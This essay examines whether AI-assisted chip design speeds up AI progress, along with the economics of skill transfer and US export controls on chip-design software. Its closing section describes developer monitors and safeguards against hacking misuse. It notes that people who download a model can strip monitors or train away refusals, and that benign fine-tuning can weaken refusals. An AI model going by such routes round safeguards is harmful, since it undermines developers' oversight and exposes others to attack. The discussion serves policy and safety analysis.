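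Circuit design is the quickest part of the chip technology loop. A factory can often start making a new design without delay, whereas a better printing machine from ASML first has to be built and installed. Still, Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to automate software research before chip technology. Much chip expertise passes between researchers without being written down, the work is more varied than software research, and many experiments require a physical laboratory.

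### When a loop speeds itself up

A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, progress slows down even though AI is helping.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a simple equation from the economics of innovation. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

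Here $A$ is the quality of the technology and $E$ is the amount of research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so doubling $A$ also doubles $E$. The extra research multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, while the increased difficulty of the remaining problems divides it by $2^{\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, that is, if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

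| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ and $\beta$ | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.70 and 1.00 |
| Speed-up from twice as many researchers | 2.64 times | 1.62 times |
| Slowdown from harder problems | 2.01 times | 2.00 times |
| Growth rate after each doubling | 1.31 times as high | 0.81 times as high |
| Months taken by five doublings in a row | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4, 10.3 |

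The values below the threshold are invented. Chan and colleagues calculated the values above it by averaging estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. With those averages, AI software would be improving ten times as fast after about 17 months.

That result is less certain than it looks. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, which is at odds with Chan and colleagues' expectation that extra researchers will duplicate one another's work. If both exponents were halved, $r$ would stay the same, but reaching the tenfold speed would take about 32 months. In two of the three areas, the plausible values of $r$ also include some below 1, and the calculation ignores any shortage of data or computing power.

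### Why chips needed more and more researchers

Chipmakers have needed more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. This doesn't show that a feedback loop in which AI improves chips and better chips speed up AI development would gradually stall, though it is often taken as evidence of that.

According to Forethought, each doubling of spending on hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, a 32-fold improvement. Companies had to hire the extra researchers. If AI did the research, 32 times the computing power per dollar could run 32 times as many automated researchers on the same budget. Achieving the next 32-fold improvement as quickly as the last would take only twice as many. In the equation, $r$ can therefore be well above 1 even as problems keep getting harder.

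The weak point is that hardware research also needs laboratories, test chips and expensive machines. The historical spending paid for these as well as labour, whereas automated researchers would add only labour. Chan and colleagues note that $r$ is lower if only the labour grows. Forethought agrees, and expects progress to get harder as chips approach physical limits, but still thinks that doubling research labour would more than double performance. That may be right for research as a whole, but it is harder to believe for circuit design alone, where the gains reported so far are mostly savings of 10 or 15 per cent in individual units.

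### From a better circuit to a better model

Suppose an AI redesign lets a chip do 10 per cent more work with the same area and power. That is a generous assumption, since savings of this size in Jalapeño's units are probably only a few per cent of the whole chip.

The design first has to be made. OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño about 13 months after its tape-out.

The new chips then join a large stock of older ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips installed in the past year provide about 70 per cent of that capacity. If all of them had the better design, total capacity would be about 7 per cent higher after a year. If only a fifth did, the gain would be about 1.4 per cent.

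More computing power then has to become a better model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. On that basis, 7 per cent more training compute adds

$$6.5 \times \ln(1.07) \approx 0.44 \text{ points}$$

The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 is one point, so this would be a real but small improvement. That also assumes all the extra power goes to training. Jalapeño is built to run finished models, so it would help mainly by freeing other chips or by running more automated researchers.

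When capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it takes about four weeks to grow by 10 per cent. A single 10 per cent gain from chip design therefore equals about a month of the industry's normal expansion, but similar gains in every generation of chips would add up.

Finally, training the new model takes about three months, and only then can it help with the next chip. Counting from the first RTL, the whole round for a chip like Jalapeño takes about 25 months: nine for design, 13 for manufacture and preparation, and three for training. If AI halved the design time, the round would still take more than 20 months, and it would take 16 even if design took no time.

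Companies can reduce the effect of this delay by starting on the next chip before the last one is ready. They can then release new chips more often, but each design still comes from a model trained on older hardware.

Delay matters because the gains from feedback compound with each round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI development in which three quantities determine how feedback behaves: its delay, its strength, and the growing difficulty of further progress. For example, if each round made AI research 10 per cent faster, a four-month loop would make it 77 per cent faster in two years. A chip loop would complete about one round in that time, for a gain of 10 per cent.

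The same skill can speed up AI development much sooner when applied to software. The kernel rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent on chips that Google already had. A developer in a hurry would probably do better to use its models on kernels first, and on circuits once the easy gains in software run out.

### What faster design leaves unchanged

Fabrication takes about as long for a good design as for a bad one. Better design can still increase a factory's output, because more chips fit on each silicon wafer when they are smaller. But if every production line is busy, a finished design has to wait, and a new factory takes years to build.

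Accelerators also need a lot of fast memory, which usually comes from other manufacturers. If there were enough memory for a million accelerators a year, and a smaller processor design allowed a factory to make 1.1 million processors from the same wafers, 100,000 of them would have no memory. Faster chip design doesn't speed up memory production, so it would help here only if the new chip needed less memory. Verkor's accelerator for compressing a language model's working data aims at roughly this problem.

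Better chips ease some electricity constraints but not others. A chip that does 10 per cent more work per watt lets a data centre do 10 per cent more computing with the same power supply, which is very valuable where power is scarce. But it doesn't get a new data centre connected to the grid or approved by its neighbours. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

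These delays could shrink. In Forethought's fastest scenario, AI software improves so much within months that AI then finds quicker ways to make chips and build factories. That is possible, but better software would have started the acceleration, and better chips would add to it later.

### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight other economists have tried to measure how close AI development is to *self-sustaining acceleration*, where AI's own contribution is enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power.

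Their condition multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates. They set the return to research at 1, because by their estimates research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year. The increase in capability is the 6.5 ECI points used above. The remaining quantity, $x$, is the proportional increase in research effort for each additional ECI point:

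$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad x > 0.15$$

So each new ECI point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at about 9 per cent. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A 9 per cent gain repeated 16 times comes to about a factor of four. (The engineers were describing Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8, so the match is loose.)

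They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The evidence for the trend includes OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates, and engineers' time is only one input to research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the recent figure to 2 to 4 per cent per point.

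Other inputs could push the conclusion the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. With that estimate and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first ten points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last six points would have been worth about 18 per cent.

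In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The conclusion that AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself seems more likely right than wrong, mainly because the fourfold figure is so generous, but the margin is unknown.

The 15 per cent threshold is also of little use for judging the effect of better chips, because the calculation holds computing power fixed and the paper leaves hardware research to future work. Better chips would therefore add to the feedback the paper measures. Revenue from better models would also add to it by paying for more chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect that effect to be slower.

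### Why some researchers expect faster progress

Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think newer systems are "likely approaching" it. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that AI is taking over a growing share of AI research, so each improvement in software speeds up more of the work. They estimate that if the research were fully automated, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

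Their case depends on software and barely on better chips. They focus on software partly because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately, while hardware gains usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give other fields a larger role. In their model, progress in one area of research helps the others, and a richer economy funds more research in all of them. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the simulation is mainly useful for showing that several weak feedback loops can accelerate growth together even if none could alone. Chip design could plausibly contribute to that 5 per cent, but the simulation also assumes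 that AI does all software research, which is by far the more demanding assumption.

These forecasts also aren't independent. Davidson worked on Forethought's analysis, the simulation, and Chan and colleagues' paper, and Halperin worked on both the simulation and Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The forecasts agree that acceleration is possible partly because they share methods and data.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that simply counting automated researchers leads to an implausible conclusion, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher in the field. It therefore separates efficiency, the research output from a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. More computing power lets a developer run more copies of an AI model,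 but the copies can't do tasks that the original can't. If those tasks hold research back, better chips will help mainly by letting developers train more capable models.

Better chips would matter most if software progress depended on computing power. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. They say that if experiments need more computing power as models get larger, the limited data available suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

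Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which a model's capability depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ like this:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If computing power $T$ is 10 and better algorithms raise $A$ from 5 to 10, capability rises from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ further to 20 adds nothing by itself, but if the developer then doubles $T$ to 20, capability rises to 400. If AI development worked this way, better algorithms would go unused until enough chips arrived, and better chip design would be worth far more than it seems to be now. The pace of AI progress would then depend heavily on factories, memory and electricity, which would be much harder for AI to speed up than design.

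## Who gains when AI skill carries over to other industries

Better chip design is worth a lot of money to whoever can sell it, even if it does little to speed up AI. The same is true of better drugs or cheaper insurance. How well a model's skills transfer partly determines whether AI developers or the firms already in those industries get that money.

### Strong and weak transfer as business assumptions

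If transfer is strong, a model that gets better at software and general reasoning also gets better at chip design, law and logistics, so its developer can enter each of those industries at little extra cost. If transfer is weak, the developer needs new data, tools and customers for each one, and the firms that have them can charge for access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer and a specialist firm could together earn $100 million a year. Each could also work alone for less. If they share the extra profit from cooperating equally, they end up with these amounts, in millions of dollars:

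| Transfer | Developer alone | Specialist alone | Developer's share of the 100 | Specialist's share of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Strong | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

When transfer is weak, the developer and the specialist could earn a total of 60 separately or 100 by cooperating. They split the extra 40 equally, so each gets 20 more than it would alone. When transfer is strong, the specialist earns less alone because it has to compete with the developer.

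This assumes only one developer has a good enough model. If two developers have models that are about equally good at everything, the specialist can ask both for a price, and they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model. Strong transfer would then benefit customers more than developers. Hsu's processor layout, which took only a few dollars' worth of tokens, is a small example. A leading developer therefore gains most from strong transfer when its rivals are well behind.

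Developers already sell one model for many kinds of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a programming model as a tool for every kind of professional work on a computer. Fast Company Middle East reports that the model scored 64.7 per cent on a test of operating a desktop computer, compared with 38.2 for its predecessor. But it only matched the general model GPT-5.2 on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of knowledge work in 44 occupations, so its advantage in coding evidently didn't help much there.

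### Bargaining power in the chip industry

OpenAI wants a part in every layer of its business, from data centres and chips to products and devices. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), argues that each layer improves the others. Engineers who know the models can design chips to suit them, cheaper computing allows better products, and people's use of the products shows the company what to improve. Owning a chip also gives OpenAI bargaining power, because with a working alternative it can turn down a supplier's price.

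Little of this depends on skill transfer, since the strategy would make sense even if OpenAI's models had contributed nothing to Jalapeño's design. OpenAI was also its own customer, so it didn't have to persuade another company to trust its first chip. It still uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and others because, as Friar acknowledges, different chips are best at different things.

Synopsys's position is better evidence about transfer. OpenAI's models can already write good RTL, but for GPT-Synopsys, OpenAI agreed to license Synopsys's EDA tools and share the revenue. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, calls them "ground-truth engineering tools". Chipmakers pay for such tools because they need an answer they can rely on before a tape-out. More proposed designs require more checks, so better models could increase demand for Synopsys's products, at least until someone builds checks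 that chipmakers trust as much. The announcement doesn't give percentages for the revenue split, which would indicate what each company's contribution is worth.

The agreement also limits what OpenAI can learn from chipmakers. OpenAI will host the model, and customers will buy computing, access to the model and tool licences as one service, but the companies have promised not to train the model on customers' data. A chipmaker that wants a model trained on its own designs will have to arrange that separately.

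According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Nvidia trains specialised models on its own RTL, documentation and engineering knowledge, which vendors of design software can't get. If transfer is weak, those records give Nvidia a major advantage over any newcomer. The advantage is smaller if a general model can learn the same things by practising with a simulator. But a simulator can only score the designs that a model tries, while a company's records may also show which ideas its engineers rejected and why. Nvidia could find out how much its records help by giving its own model and a leading general one the same design task.

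AMD's case suggests an outcome between the two extremes. OpenAI's model reportedly improved AMD's circuits, but AMD still owns the designs, decides which changes to use and sells the processors.

### What else an industry has to change

Economists call a technology *general-purpose* if most industries can use it, it keeps improving, and its users have to find new ways of working to get the full benefit. Electricity is the standard example. Many early factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

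AI may spread as the transistor did. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who compared AI to the transistor, a technology that scaled well and reached every part of the economy. The firms that make such a technology don't necessarily take over the industries that use it, and transistor makers, for example, didn't end up running banks or airlines.

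One reason is that much of the necessary investment happens inside the customer's business. Suppose a hospital group pays $1 million a year for an AI that schedules operations, and spends $10 million on connecting it to patient records, retraining staff and changing how surgeons share operating theatres. If the developer doubles its price, the group can switch to another model and keep most of what it has built. But if the system works with only one model, the group would have to pay for much of that work again to switch, so the developer could charge more.

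The gains can arrive slowly even if skill transfers perfectly. A model might schedule surgeries better than any person on the day of its release and still make no difference in a hospital where half the records are on paper.

### Broad automation or research

Epoch AI argues that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than from research and development (R&D). It starts from US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988. It estimates that privately funded R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and publicly funded R&D about the same, which together make up roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from equipping workers with more machinery and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

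It then compares how much output responds to each input. For labour the figure is 0.6, so 10 per cent more labour would raise output by about 6 per cent. It estimates that the figure for R&D is about a fifth of that, so 10 per cent more R&D would raise output by a little over 1 per cent. Even if R&D were the sole source of *total factor productivity* growth (output growth that more labour and capital can't explain), its figure would be about 0.3, still half of labour's.

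But these figures also support putting AI into research first. Epoch AI notes that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. If research has a fifth of the effect for a twentieth of the cost, an extra dollar spent on research labour raises output about four times as much as an extra dollar spent on ordinary labour. The true ratio is probably lower, because some of the effect of R&D comes from its equipment. While AI workers are scarce, society might gain most by using them for research. A developer might still earn more from office work, because much of the benefit of research goes to people who never paid for it.

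The growth figures may also understate R&D's contribution. Firms buy new machines partly because someone has invented better ones, but the calculation counts the extra output as capital's contribution. Epoch AI accepts that the figures may miss some of R&D's effect but doubts that they miss enough to make R&D the main source of growth.

Epoch AI also argues that research is hard to automate. It listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. Most of the others involve laboratory work, equipment or running a long project. By the time AI can do all of this work, it should be able to do most other jobs too. The labels are Epoch AI's own guesses, and some look doubtful. For example, it counts teaching laboratory procedures as pure reasoning.

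Even if much of the economics is right, economic value may be the wrong measure for governments, according to one reply. Research in a few fields, such as AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons, could add more to a country's power than a much larger economic gain in retail or office work. A government that fears falling behind would then push AI into those fields first. AI research might adopt AI early anyway, because researchers' salaries are high, regulation is light, and one good idea can make up for many failed ones, whereas a single failure in surgery can kill a patient.

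Both arguments could be right, because they are based on different measures. They also overlap, because a country with better weapon designs still needs factories, workers and electricity to build the weapons.

Governments therefore have reasons to care about transfer too. Several of their options work differently depending on how strong it is:

| Option | If transfer is strong | If transfer is weak |
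|---|---|---|
| Limit rivals' access to AI chips | Slows rivals in many fields at once | Slows them mainly in fields that need large models |
| Limit rivals' access to specialist software | Rivals may use general models to help replace it | Rivals have fewer ways around it |
| Fund data and testing facilities in chosen industries | Helps firms adopt AI, but models may improve without it | Largely determines where models become useful |
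| Stop a leading developer from favouring its own businesses | Matters in many industries | Matters mainly where it also controls specialist data |

### A short-lived ban on chip-design software

In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent letters telling the main EDA companies that they needed a licence to supply their software to China, without issuing the usual public rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that such letters normally name particular customers, while these covered every company in the country. Chinese firms could keep using copies they had already installed, but the EDA companies couldn't send them updates, patches or other support.

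According to Caixin Global (2025), Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold 80 to 90 per cent of China's $3.75 billion EDA market. The ban also hurt these suppliers. Synopsys (2025) reported receiving its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts for the year.

On 2 July, Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had lifted the restrictions. In *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal*, Bloomberg's Hawkins describes a bargain in which Washington allowed exports of EDA software, ethane and jet engines, and Beijing agreed to approve exports of critical minerals faster. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, told her that the restrictions would have dealt "a decisive blow" to Huawei's schedule for its next chips. The ban lasted less than six weeks, far too short to test his prediction, but it may still have encouraged Chinese customers to look for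 other suppliers.

A similar ban might be weaker against a country with capable general models. Verkor's system and Hsu both produced processor layouts with free tools. A model good at programming could also help Chinese companies write their own EDA software, which may be the more serious threat to a ban because the main product is software. Agents could get more out of copies of EDA software already installed by running them day and night and learning from the results.

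But those layouts were of fairly simple processors, and Verkor's used an academic manufacturing process. A commercial chip needs checks that match a particular factory's process, and the factory has to trust the results. Even OpenAI relied on the standard tools for Jalapeño's final checks, and a Chinese company with an equally good model would probably need them too. OpenAI had little reason to build a replacement because it could buy the tools, but a company under a long ban would have a much stronger reason to build its own.

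AI could even make a ban easier to enforce. An installed copy of an EDA program keeps working after its supplier stops sending updates, but GPT-Synopsys will run on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI could cut off a customer immediately. And if training a chip-design model requires running trusted tools many thousands of times, a company without those tools will find it harder to train a replacement.

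Hosting would also make it harder for a customer to use the tools under a false name, which has happened with ordinary sales. BIS reports that Cadence admitted committing 56 violations between 2015 and 2020 by selling about $45 million of design tools and technology to a Chinese military university through an alias.

### What better design can't replace

Controls on manufacturing constrain buyers largely regardless of how good their design models are, because a model that can design an excellent accelerator doesn't provide the machines to make it. In December 2024, the United States restricted chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that some of these rules cover machines made entirely abroad if they contain a chip of US origin.

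A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by restricting chips according to who designed them. Manufacturers anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that one aim is to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made at foreign factories. This restriction matters more as those companies get better at design.

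The same rule limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides such companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 processors. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service wasn't subject to export rules.

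If general models can do a good deal of specialist design work, access to the models matters as well as access to chips. The November rule removes a 2025 control on exporting the *weights* (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced models. The government had already said it wouldn't enforce that control. But the rule's limits on data centres can also apply when a data centre's customer trains or supplies AI models for Chinese companies, so the government keeps some influence over who can use the models.

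### Dangerous skills as by-products

Transfer can also give a model dangerous skills that its developer did not intend to teach. Hacking is the clearest case to examine because it depends heavily on programming and because two leading developers' models became much better at hacking in 2026.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes Anthropic's new general-purpose model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". A third-party summary with the same title (2026) reports that the model found long-standing bugs in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD and turned known weaknesses into working attacks without help. The summary attributes these abilities to general improvements in reasoning and understanding code, not to training aimed at them.

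Within two months, OpenAI cited both general progress and direct training as causes of capability gains. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) links gains in specific capabilities to general progress and lists much stronger cybersecurity skills among the improvements. Fast Company Middle East describes the model's successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as the first that OpenAI trained directly to find software vulnerabilities and the first it rated as having "high" cyber capability.

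None of this is a controlled experiment. A model's pretraining data may include thousands of reports on security flaws, even if nobody later trained it to hack. Training a model to repair software also teaches much of the skill needed for hacking, because fixing a memory error requires finding it first. Transfer from programming to hacking is therefore much more plausible than transfer from programming to something like making a virus in a laboratory.

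If developers have to teach a dangerous skill directly, governments can regulate that training. They could, for example, require a licence to train a model on hacking tasks, much as they already limit who may handle certain pathogens. A developer that wanted to avoid the field could leave those tasks out of training.

If hacking skill follows from ordinary coding ability, a developer could obey such a rule and still release a model that breaks into computers. Banning the training that produced the skill would mean banning training on software, which no government is likely to do. Rules would have to depend on what the finished model can do, whatever its developer intended. They could still be specific to a field, with one test for hacking and another for biology, but a developer would have to run both tests even on a model built to write accounting software.

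Anthropic and OpenAI already add safeguards for specific fields after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automatic monitors look for suspicious activity by GPT-5.3-Codex users and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

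These safeguards work whether the skill was a goal or a by-product, but monitoring requires guessing what a user intends. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer making repairs or from someone planning an attack. It has therefore begun a pilot that gives trusted defenders access to its most capable models first. The safeguards also depend on the developer running the model, because people who can download a model can remove the monitors or train away its refusals.

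Training can also weaken refusals by accident, as happened when Ren and colleagues trained models on harmless mathematics problems. A developer that tested only for new skills would miss this, so it needs to repeat its safety tests after training a model in fields that seem unrelated to safety.
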